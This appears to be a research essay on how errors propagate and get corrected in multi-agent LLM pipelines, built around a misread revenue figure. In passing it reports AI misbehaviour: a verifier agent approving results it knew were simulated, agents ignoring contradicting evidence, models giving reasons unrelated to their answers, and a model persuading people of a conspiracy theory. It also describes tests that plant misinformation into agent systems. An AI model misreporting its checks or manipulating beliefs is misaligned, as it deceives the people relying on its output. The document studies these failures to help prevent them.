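*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ,

where *W* contains the estimated response across each arrow, and *L* is the number of arrows in the longest route. A chain of four agents has three arrows, so the sum stops at *W*³. The method treats each turn in a discussion as a separate step, which means that even agents who talk for several rounds form no loops. The absence of loops made the spectral threshold useless for a one-way chain, but here it guarantees a finite answer.

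The researchers compared the predictions with results on new questions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. REPA's correlation averaged 0.84 across the three models. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without information about the agents in between, averaged 0.47. On a wider set of ten subjects, REPA's correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

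REPA predicted the size of the change much less well. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. A designer could use REPA to identify the most vulnerable setup, but not to estimate how badly an error would affect that setup.

REPA's advantage in ranking may also come partly from using information about where the error entered. The direct regression fits a single formula to shared and single-agent errors together. Since shared errors do much more damage, a regression with a separate formula for each type might have come closer to 0.84.

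The predictions also depend on the judge model. In a separate check, its scores for factual errors agreed well with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 (a concordance of 0.87 out of 1), but its scores for hallucinations agreed less well (0.60). Yu and colleagues note that this check does not validate the earlier measurements that the prediction results are based on.

A large predicted change can also mean that an agent will catch the planted error. An agent that responds by writing "this figure contradicts the source" has changed its output in the way a designer would want.

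## Why the original error is hard to find

Suppose someone who knows the company tells its managers that the revenue report is wrong. The managers have every message the four agents sent and want to know which agent made the mistake. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step responsible for a wrong final result.

### The earliest correction that would have saved the report

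A common definition relies on imagined corrections. Take a run that ended in a wrong answer, replace the output of one step with a correct one, and let the later steps run again. If the final answer is now right, that step is a candidate. The responsible step is the earliest candidate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, give a formal version, which amounts to

*t*\* = min { *t* : *y*(*τ*) ≠ *a* and *y*(*τ*ₜ) = *a* },

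where *τ* is the original run, *τ*ₜ is the run with step *t* corrected, *y* is the final answer of a run, and *a* is the right answer.

In the revenue example, changing the retrieval agent's $840 million to $480 million would give the analyst the right input and correct the report. But changing the analyst's percentages to 6.7% and 12.5% would also correct the report, as would changing the writer's explanation or having the editor replace it. All four steps are therefore candidates for the original error, and the retrieval agent is responsible only because it came first.

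This assumes that a correct output is a true one. If an output only has to be faithful to the agent's input, the retrieval agent is the only one that could be responsible. It is responsible under both definitions here, but if the accounts themselves contained a misprint, it would be responsible for copying the misprint only under the first definition, and no agent would be responsible under the second.

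### Second errors, random reruns and reviewers

The definition works less well when a run contains more than one error. Suppose the analyst also uses the wrong formula for growth. Correcting the revenue figure no longer fixes the report, but replacing the analyst's percentages with the correct ones does. The analyst is then responsible for everything under this definition, including the swapped digits.

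Second errors seem to be fairly common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. In 26 runs, a second, causally independent error also reached the final failure. The researchers have no figures on whether people would agree with Claude's labels, so these counts are provisional.

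Model output also varies between runs, so one successful rerun proves little. Suppose the later agents would reach the right answer in 30% of reruns without any correction. An irrelevant step then has a 30% chance of looking like a candidate. If an investigator tests ten irrelevant steps once each, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will look like a candidate (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

The remedy is to rerun the original step as well as the corrected one. If the corrected step leads to success in 80% of reruns and the original in 30%, the correction raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called ReplayRCA that makes this kind of comparison, pairing each changed action with a "placebo" rerun of the original.

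Rerunning from a point before the error can also mislead. Suppose a planner had chosen the company before the retrieval agent opened the accounts. If everything after the planner's step runs again, the retrieval agent copies the digits again, probably correctly this time. The planner's step then looks responsible, although the planner did nothing wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which measures how resampling a step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes, includes a rule for this problem.

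Under the definition, the editor isn't responsible because the error was already there, but a manager who wants to prevent the next mistake may care more about the editor's step. An editor instructed to open the accounts would catch misreadings of any figure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible attributions, and proposes reporting them all with the reasoning behind each. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits any fix that works, whether or not it addresses the earliest cause.

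People who apply the definition often disagree. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students labelled failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. The annotators for *AgentHallu* initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time, but their runs averaged only 7.6 steps, and they had a model's suggestions to work from.

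### Why a complete log is not enough

An investigator who searches the revenue log for a step that makes no sense won't find one, because each later step follows from its input. The retrieval agent's message looks as sound as the rest unless the log also contains the accounts, and a log of only messages may not. *ReplayRCA* cites *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) as showing that attribution improves when investigators have full execution traces and an environment they can rerun.

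Searching the log for the false claim doesn't help much either. The phrase "buying market share" first appears in the writer's draft, so searching for it would lead to the writer, and searching for "86.7%" would lead to the analyst. Only someone who recalculates the percentage will think of searching for $840 million.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe a real case much like this one. In a travel-planning task, an accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as totals for two nights. One of these prices went into the trip's budget and survived repeated checks. A later step corrected a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but left the accommodation total unchanged. The sums could look right to anyone who didn't know that the listed prices were per night.

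The visible failure often comes long after the error that caused it. Wang and colleagues studied runs from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, and found that the error typically began about 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) examined 25 failed runs and, in 12 of them, moved the blame from the point where the failure surfaced to an earlier action.

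Logs often contain the evidence needed to question an error. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An investigator reading the log can overlook this evidence too.

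A log also records what each agent wrote, but not which inputs the agent relied on. If the writer had received the analyst's percentages along with a press release about a price cut, either could have prompted the remark about market share. The writer's explanation might not establish which one did. The investigator would have to remove one of the inputs and run the writer again, unless the agents had kept a provenance record, which links each claim to its sources.

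### How models search a failed run

Long logs are slow for people to read, so researchers have tried using models instead. The first benchmark for this, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and other tools. In 126 of them, a manager agent automatically assembled a team of specialists. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which a central agent directs a web browser, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal. Human annotators labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run.

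The simplest way to find the original error is to give a model the whole log and ask which agent made the error and at which step. The log includes the outcome, but the model has to find one sentence among many, most of them irrelevant.

A second method shows the model one step at a time and stops at the first error the model reports. The model has to check each step, but can't yet see the later steps that would show an error's consequences. It may report a harmless slip that a later agent repaired, or pass over a false figure that still looks reasonable.

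In a third method, a model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices. If the model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A restated error makes the choice harder, because the first half contains the false figure and the second half contains everything built on it.

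*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) proposes a more elaborate method called ECHO. For each step, it keeps the neighbouring steps in full, the key reasoning from steps two or three away, short summaries of steps four to six away, and only milestones from the rest. Three analysts, drawn from a pool of six with different instructions, then judge the run. One might demand strong evidence while another questions every assumption. They vote on which agent made the error and at which step, and more confident votes count for more.

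The table shows how often each method was right on Who&When when it didn't have the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: exact step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log | 52.9% | 2.1% | 53.0% | 14.5% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
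| Halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| ECHO | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |

Reading the whole log identified the agent fairly well but did worse than guessing at identifying the step. On the automatic teams' runs, all three simple methods did worse than random guessing at finding the exact step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap on the Magentic-One runs, where GPT-4o identified the correct agent 59.8% of the time and the correct step 6.9% of the time. A model can score well at identifying agents even when its reasons for blaming them are wrong.

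ECHO has weaknesses that matter for the snowball effect. It treats nearby steps as more important and keeps only milestones from distant ones, such as a cause 50 steps back. It also selects text by matching patterns such as "therefore" or "failed", which don't appear in a plain statement that revenue was $840 million. Its voting assumes that the analysts judge independently, but they all run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the Magentic-One runs, with the correct answer supplied, ECHO came within five steps of the labelled error step 61.4% of the time, close enough that an engineer could find the error by reading eleven steps.

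The labels in Who&When are also questionable. Wang and colleagues found in the logs that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the central agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark attributes the failure to an agent other than the central one in 21 of those 25 runs. An earlier mistake may still have mattered in those runs, but the label doesn't show where the final answer came from.

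### Finding the step in *AgentHallu*

Liu and colleagues focused on runs that end in a plausible answer, so their benchmark is closer to the revenue report. It has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, and 443 of them contain a hallucination that led to a wrong result. The runs aren't labeled as correct or faulty, so the model first has to classify each one. If it marks a faulty run as correct, it also misses the step that caused the error.

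With the whole log in one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the responsible step most often, 41.1% of the time. GPT-5 found it 32.7% of the time, and random guessing would find it 8.7% of the time. When GPT-5 read one step at a time, its accuracy rose to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's on whole logs, but it used 3.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5's accuracy on whole logs fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of eleven or more.

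Errors in using tools, such as calling a tool with the wrong arguments or failing to call one, were the hardest to trace. To notice a missing call, a reader has to know what the agent should have looked up. In the paper's detailed results, five proprietary models traced these errors with an average accuracy of 11.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with 19.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%, although the paper's introduction attributes the 11.6% average to Gemini.

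All these scores come from runs chosen to be difficult. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully agreed, so scores on ordinary runs might be higher.

### Testing a suspect by replay

A model that reads a log can only propose a cause. Counterfactual replay tests the proposal by changing the suspected step and rerunning what follows. *DoVer* (2025) tests each attribution by keeping everything before the suspected step, editing that step, and checking whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes single steps and reruns what follows, looking for the smallest repair that works.

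Replay matches the definition of the responsible step most closely, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for requiring it. But the investigator needs a way to tell whether the replayed result is right, which for the revenue report means the true figures or someone who can recognise a correct report.

The investigator also has to guess which statement to test. Editing the writer's remark about market share can repair the report and seem to confirm that the writer was at fault, even if the original error was in the revenue figure. An investigator won't think to change that figure unless they already suspect it. Some runs are also hard to repeat because a website has since changed or an agent has already sent the email.

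### Results by late 2026

Newer models have improved the scores on Who&When. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods, including ECHO and the three simple ones, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs, but in 2.8% to 13.2% of the longer runs in LongRCA Bench. Length may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because the tasks and the teams of agents also differ.

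The researchers' own method reached 24.1%. It uses summaries to find suspicious steps, then checks the original text of those steps. It also retrieves the instruction the agent received, to judge whether the agent introduced the error or inherited it. That is the right question to ask about the analyst's percentages, but the method needs a log that includes the handoff instructions.

The method identified the responsible agent 51.1% of the time. Always guessing the agent most often at fault in each of the benchmark's five sources would have scored 40.3%, so the method's improvement over guessing this way was modest. ECHO, the best of the earlier methods, scored 27.5%.

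Small models trained for attribution can do much better on some tests. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the agent and 63.9% in identifying the step on a mixture of maths, code and agent tasks. *AgenTracer*, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on Who&When. A trained model may partly learn where errors usually occur. *StepFinder* (2026), for example, deliberately favours early steps. In the revenue chain, this preference would point to the retrieval agent even if that agent had copied every digit correctly.

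### How often verification fails

Another way to study failed runs is to classify what went wrong. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST (March 2025), sorts failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 200 runs, which attributed 41.8% of failures to specifications, 36.9% to misalignment between agents, and 21.3% to verification. Verification failures include stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and approving a wrong result. Given MAST's date, its original figures describe models that are now old.

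*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the rates were 83% and 43%. Part of the difference between failed and successful runs follows from the definition, since a run whose checker approves a wrong answer has both failed and verified incorrectly.

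Knowing that verification failed isn't enough to find where the error began. Someone who knows only that the editor failed, for example, still has to look for the $840 million. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 runs. Of these, 16 began with a bad decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a garbled handoff, 4 with a misread or ignored observation, and 2 with a faulty brief.

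### Whether the benchmarks contain restated errors

The benchmarks differ a lot in how far an error can travel.

| Benchmark | Runs | Average steps | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22.2 | Natural |
| AgentHallu | 693 | 7.6 | Natural |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | Planted |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156.3 | Natural |

Who&When Pro replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the step where each failure began is known. But its runs are short, so agents have few chances to restate the error. AgentHallu includes 46 runs in which an agent misrepresented material while summarising it. These test whether a model can find an error that a summary introduced, not an earlier error that a summary obscured.

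Many failures in the Who&When benchmark are easy to see. Wang and colleagues studied 95 runs, nearly all from this benchmark. In 23 of them the system gave no answer, and in 33 agents repeated steps. Only 10 began like the revenue example, with an agent misreading or dropping information it already had. Those errors took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts, though 10 cases are too few to establish a difference.

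LongRCA Bench is the most relevant of the four because its runs are long and its definition of the responsible step explicitly excludes steps where an agent merely passes an error on. It contains at least one error that changed form and survived checking, the one involving nightly prices. But its labels record only the responsible agent and step, with a written explanation, so we can't tell from its scores whether errors are harder to trace when agents restate them than when agents repeat them word for word.

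Singh and Pawar's 346 planted figures would suit such a comparison, but their detectors only had to flag an error at each stage, not trace it to its source.

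## Why the error is hard to correct once found

Suppose the managers trace the mistake to the retrieval agent, and someone replaces $840 million with $480 million throughout the report. The report still contains the results derived from the wrong figure: the 86.7% growth rate, the 7.1% margin, and the claim that the firm is buying market share. If the final draft never mentioned the $840 million, the replacement changes nothing.

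A partial correction can mislead too. If someone recalculates growth but forgets the margin, the report shows sales up by 6.7% and a margin of 7.1%, when the true margin is 12.5%. A writer could easily explain these figures as those of an ordinary company in a crowded market.

Everything that depends on the revenue figure has to be corrected too. In a chain of four agents, the simplest way is to put the right figure into the first handoff and have the analyst, writer and editor redo their work. This gets harder once other agents have copied the growth rate into their own notes, or a manager has signed a contract because of it. Finding everything that needs correcting then requires a record of what each result and decision was based on.

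### How a truth maintenance system withdraws a belief

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. As the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains, the system marks each belief IN if the reasoning program currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't. It also stores each belief's justifications, which list the beliefs it follows from.

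With such records, correcting the revenue report would take four steps.

1. Mark the reading of $840 million OUT.
2. Find every belief whose justification includes that reading. These are the growth rate and the margin. Neither has another justification, so both go OUT.
3. Do the same for whatever rests on those two, which takes out the explanation and then the editor's approval.
4. Stop when no more beliefs change.

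| Belief | What it rests on | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $840 million | Retrieval agent's reading | OUT |
| Last year's revenue was $450 million | Retrieval agent's reading | IN |
| Operating profit was $60 million | Retrieval agent's reading | IN |
| Growth was 86.7% | Both revenue figures | OUT |
| The margin was 7.1% | This year's revenue and profit | OUT |
| The firm is buying market share | Growth and margin | OUT |
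| The report is sound | The percentages and the explanation | OUT |

OUT means unsupported, not false. The firm might still be buying market share, and if a press release had said so, the explanation would have a second justification and stay IN. The system shows the analyst which calculations to repeat but doesn't work out the new growth rate.

Doyle's system doesn't let beliefs justify each other in a circle. In the hypothetical factory that Reid and colleagues describe, orders based on a misread forecast later look like evidence of demand. If the reading of the chart goes OUT and the forecast and the orders are then justified only by each other, they go OUT too.

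The same records help when the first sign of trouble is a contradiction. Suppose the system also had a figure of $420 million for operating costs. Revenue minus costs would then be $420 million, not the stated profit of $60 million. The justifications trace back to the readings of revenue, costs and profit. At least one of these must be wrong, but the records can't show which.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a system that instead stores, with each belief, every set of basic assumptions that would be enough to support it. The growth rate has one set, containing the two revenue readings. With the press release, the explanation has two sets, one with all three readings and the other with only the press release. A belief survives if at least one of its sets contains nothing that has been withdrawn. The system can therefore keep both $840 million and $480 million and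 show what follows from each, which would be useful while the managers were unsure which figure was right.

### Receipts for conclusions

Agents that write prose seldom leave such records. The writer has both percentages in its context when it writes "The firm is buying market share", but the sentence doesn't mention them. When the writer passes on only that sentence, the next agent can't trace it back to the percentages. Asking the writer for its reasons afterwards may not help, because models sometimes give reasons that had little to do with their answer.

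*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured how much damage this does. Claude Sonnet read the abstracts of 300 cancer research papers and built a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements that other agents can search. The graph held 24,381 items, including extracted claims, decisions that two names meant the same thing, inferred links and short summaries. Journals had retracted 61 of the 300 papers. Choudhary counted a search as contaminated if its top ten results included an item that the model did not produce when the retracted papers were left out.

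Deleting the claims taken directly from the retracted papers, as existing systems do, lowered the share of contaminated searches only from 32.2% to 28.0%. Most of the damage was in links and summaries that never mentioned a retracted paper.

Rebuilding the whole graph doesn't show what the retractions changed. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248. A rebuild would remove the retracted claims, and for a single short report that may be enough. But it would also change thousands of sound items that people may already have checked or used.

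So Choudhary had the model write a receipt when it created each item, listing alternative sets of source statements that supported it, much as de Kleer's system does. A program could then remove any item that had lost its support, without calling a model again. This cut the share of contaminated searches to 0.8%.

To test the receipts, Choudhary showed the model only the evidence that remained and asked it five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Receipts for summaries were wrong about two-thirds of the time in the main tests and 41% of the time across ten more sets of retractions, nearly always because they listed support that wasn't there. Each receipt covered a whole summary, so a source that supported one sentence could make all the others count as supported. With a receipt for each sentence, the model was right 100% of the time in one test and 88% in the other, but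 it also wrote 857 sentences of about seven words instead of 181 of about sixteen.

Handling the alternative sets more carefully may help little in practice. A simpler rule, which deleted everything that had a withdrawn source, removed all the contamination and lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the results that a perfect clean-up would have kept. For a revenue report, deleting slightly too much seems better than deleting too little, because an analyst can quickly redo a calculation.

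All these scores depend on the model's own report of what it would still conclude. If it learned a claim in training and still reproduces it, the claim counts as surviving even when no remaining paper supports it.

### Old conclusions in long-term memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, so a mistake in one report can carry over into later tasks. Agents in the AI Village kept invented "facts" in their notes this way.

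Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied agents that publish things such as software packages. An agent checks a package, records that it passed, and relies on that record the next time. Many conversations later, a user mentions that a signing key is no longer valid. The package depends on the key through several other components, but the user doesn't mention the package.

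An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with an ordinary memory of separate facts, published 62% (844 of 1,364) of the items that should have failed because a component they depended on had failed. The rate rose from 55% when the failed component was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away. Among the items the agent judged from an outdated note without checking, 318 had a record of the failed component in the agent's context, and it still published 199 of them.

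The notes in this experiment were true when the agent wrote them, unlike the $840 million revenue figure. But a false premise creates the same problem. Someone can correct the revenue figure in one note while the 86.7% growth rate calculated from it remains in another.

The researchers' own system, Tether, records which versions each verdict depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these dependencies and marks any verdict with a failed component "unsettled". With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Treating every old verdict as unsettled after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

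Tether depends on catching the links between items. When the user described a dependency in one conversation and the agent checked the item in another, the share of failing items published rose to between 9% and 22%. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when it had all the links and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A handoff that drops the accounts creates a similar gap, because the next agent can't record a source it never saw.

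Several other systems follow dependencies. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports finding every statement affected by a withdrawal if it has the correct links. *TRACE* (2026) looks for links after the fact. It proposes pairs of statements that might conflict, then checks each pair against the original observations, since two notes on the same topic may both still be true. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that unfinished repairs should carry over, so if the analyst fails to recalculate the margin today, the next round of corrections should include it.

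Tracing which notes depend on an outdated one may make little difference when an agent has only a few notes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a system that marks outdated notes and then marks whatever depends on them. It answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Without the second step, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference just short of statistical significance. Each case had only six old notes, so the model usually saw the new information anyway. The researchers had also supplied all the links between notes by hand.

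The same experiments give a good reason to keep a false figure on file. A system that overwrote old notes answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. If the retrieval agent's note is changed from $840 million to $480 million with no record of the old figure, nobody can later explain why last month's report mentioned buying market share. Keeping the old figure in the note and marking it as withdrawn preserves that explanation.

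### When a retracted claim keeps its influence

Readers who know that a claim has been corrected may still reason from it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire, including people who remembered the correction. Giving readers another cause for the fire reduced the effect.

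This suggests that a correction to the revenue report should replace the explanation as well as the numbers. A manager who reads only that "the market share claim was wrong" still needs an explanation for the company's results that year. It is probably better to write that the firm grew modestly at a higher margin.

Corrections can also work very well. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), conversations with a model strengthened people's belief in a conspiracy theory. The people then learned that the model had misled them, and another copy of it rebutted each false claim. Afterwards, they believed the theory less than they had before the conversation. However, the study measured belief in the theory itself, and continued influence shows up mostly in what people later infer.

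Language models show something similar. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It measured how likely each model was to continue with the old day or the new one. In the control texts, Thursday was the day of a different event.

In eight of nine models, the old value still influenced the answer after the correction. It raised the odds of the old answer against the new one by a factor of about 1.8 to 10 compared with the control, though the correct day could still be much more likely. In six models, preventing the answer from drawing directly on the old statement made no difference, because the text after it, including the correction, already carried its influence. Deleting the $840 million from a long conversation might therefore help less than starting a new conversation.

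Models vary a lot in how firmly they hold on to a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that changed the right answer. On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of such cases, Qwen3-32B in 48%, and GPT-5-mini in only 2%. On another kind of reasoning, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer only 5% of the time, so a designer can't assume that a model good at revising one kind of conclusion will be good at revising another.

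### Rereading the accounts without the draft

An agent that has never seen the draft has no earlier answer to defend. It can copy the revenue figure directly from the accounts and compare it with the retrieval agent's. This interrupts the snowball effect when the retrieval agent's figure would otherwise be accepted, before any agent uses it in a calculation.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) shows that a model's earlier reasoning can make its errors much harder to correct. On questions the model had first got wrong, a short note containing the correct answer fixed 80.2% of answers when the model started afresh, but only 23.3% when its own reasoning was still in view. Part of this gap existed without any note, but most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for that. An explanation raised the 23.3% figure to 71.4%.

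Starting afresh also made the model easier to mislead. A short note with a wrong answer changed 27.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 1.9% when it could see its own reasoning. So the second reader should get the accounts and the question, but not anyone else's opinion of the answer.

Reviewers also seem less likely to correct an earlier verdict when they can see it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model judge corrected 21.6% of wrong labels when it couldn't see them and 11.3% when it could. The prompt that showed the labels also included other new details, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

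Supplying the source may matter more than supplying the right number. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models whose memory had lost details of the original material. When the researchers gave Claude Opus only the correct value, it used it in 22% of trials and declined to answer in the rest. With the original source restored, models recovered nearly every arithmetic answer, even when the researchers told them only that something was off. The two strongest models also rejected a confidently stated wrong value every time. An 8-billion-parameter model usually gave in when the researchers kept pushing or supplied a forged source.

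A second reading catches errors best when the readers' mistakes are independent. Suppose two readers each misread the revenue in one of every 100 reports, independently, and that two misreadings give the same wrong number one time in ten. They would then agree on a wrong number in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 of reports, or one in 100,000. They would disagree in about 2% of reports, and each of those would need a third reading. But if half of all misreadings come from a smudge that makes both readers see the same wrong number, they would agree on it in about one report in 200.

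Reading the accounts one extra time for every report takes much less work than repeating the whole chain, but it doesn't protect against an analyst who uses the wrong formula or a writer who invents a reason.

### Using different models for different jobs

A designer can put another model in the editor's role to interrupt approval. This adds little work if the designer was going to run an editor anyway. But the new editor still needs the accounts, and the studies of correlated errors suggest it may share many of the old one's blind spots.

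Choudhary's experiment is another reason for modest expectations. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet in judging which conclusions still stood, the two models agreed on 91% to 92% of the items they could decide. Opus was stricter in five of their six disagreements. Both models come from Anthropic, so a model from another company might have differed more.

### Extra review when an agent seems unsure

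Reviewing only the answers that look uncertain takes less work. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a system called HASSUM, in which a managing agent gives questions to workers. For every worker's response, the system generates four more at a setting that allows variety, then compares the responses in two ways.

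Semantic entropy sorts the responses into groups with the same meaning and calculates

*H* = −∑ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of responses in group *i*. It is zero when all the responses mean the same thing. Semantic density represents each response as a point in a space of meanings and measures how closely the points cluster. The manager accepts a response if density is at least 0.8 and entropy at most 1.1. Otherwise it usually asks again, tries another worker or consults several.

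| Test | Accuracy without the measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, refusing harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA, avoiding common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench, following instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR, long deductions | 73% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro Law | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 96% | 93% |
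| MuSiQue, combining facts from documents | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA, combining facts from documents | 68% | 54% |

MuSiQue and HotpotQA, the two tests that most resemble work in a chain, had the largest losses. Asking again repaired few errors on these tests and turned many right answers wrong. Most results come from a single run of each set-up, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

HASSUM also has trouble correcting a worker's confident mistakes. Asked whether the founder of the University of Pittsburgh had much in common with the television judge Judith Sheindlin, a worker named the wrong founder, Andrew Mellon. Using entropy alone, the system accepted the false biography at once. With density alone, the manager asked again, received an answer that still relied on wrong assumptions about the founder, and accepted it because density had risen to 0.803. On StrategyQA, using either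 measure alone did worse than using neither.

The thresholds would work poorly for the revenue figure. If the retrieval agent reads $840 million once and then $480 million four times, the entropy is only 0.50. The maximum entropy for two competing figures is ln 2, or 0.69, well short of 1.1. Density would probably be high, since the sentences differ in only two digits. A program that compared the numbers would detect the disagreement.

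Even that program would find nothing later in the chain, because the analyst calculates 86.7% from the false figure every time, so its five answers agree.

HASSUM needs at least five responses from a worker where an ordinary system needs one, not counting retries. It may also intervene less often as models improve. GPT-5.4 workers had an average entropy of 0.06, compared with 0.95 for the small models in the main tests, but the system's accuracy was about the same with either. The stronger model rarely showed uncertainty, and HASSUM would have let its confident mistakes through.

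### Correcting messages on the way

Another remedy is to correct a false message before the next agent reads it, so that no agent has to withdraw conclusions later. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a two-stage system that identifies and corrects false claims, taking the goal of the agents' task into account. The paper also introduces MisinfoTask, a set of realistic tasks for testing how well groups of agents withstand planted misinformation. Xie and colleagues' claim-tracking layer also acts before the next agent reads a message, but it compares claims with a stored record.

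A corrector that relies only on a model's existing knowledge might fix a wrong date for a famous event, but it has no basis for correcting one company's revenue. Even having the relevant knowledge doesn't guarantee a correction. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that were given misinformation about questions they could otherwise answer, and were instructed to correct it, still followed it 31% of the time. Those models are now old, and a separate corrector with only that job may do better.

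An agent that rewrites a message to correct it may also replace a true figure with a false one, and the next agent never sees the original. Attaching the correction to the original message avoids this, but the next agent then has to decide which figure to use.

### What false alarms cost

Checking every handoff can interrupt many sound runs, even if each check is fairly good. Suppose ten independent checks each object to 5% of sound runs. The chance that a sound run passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so false alarms interrupt about 40% of sound runs. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

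How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Ten such checks average half a false alarm per sound run. That works out to 50 cents per run if each alarm triggers a $1 automatic rereading of the accounts, or 10 minutes if each takes 20 minutes of an accountant's time. A false alarm can also do direct harm by prompting an agent to replace a right answer, as HASSUM's losses on HotpotQA show.

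Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 runs contain an error. Ten checks would interrupt about 393 of the 980 sound runs, so even if they caught all 20 errors, only about one in 21 interrupted runs would contain an error. A single check that caught 15 of the errors would interrupt 49 sound runs, and nearly a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

The first of Singh and Pawar's gates, which had the correct figures, caught about that share of errors, and the later gates caught few more. A designer who can include only one check should therefore probably put it right after the retrieval agent and give it access to the accounts.
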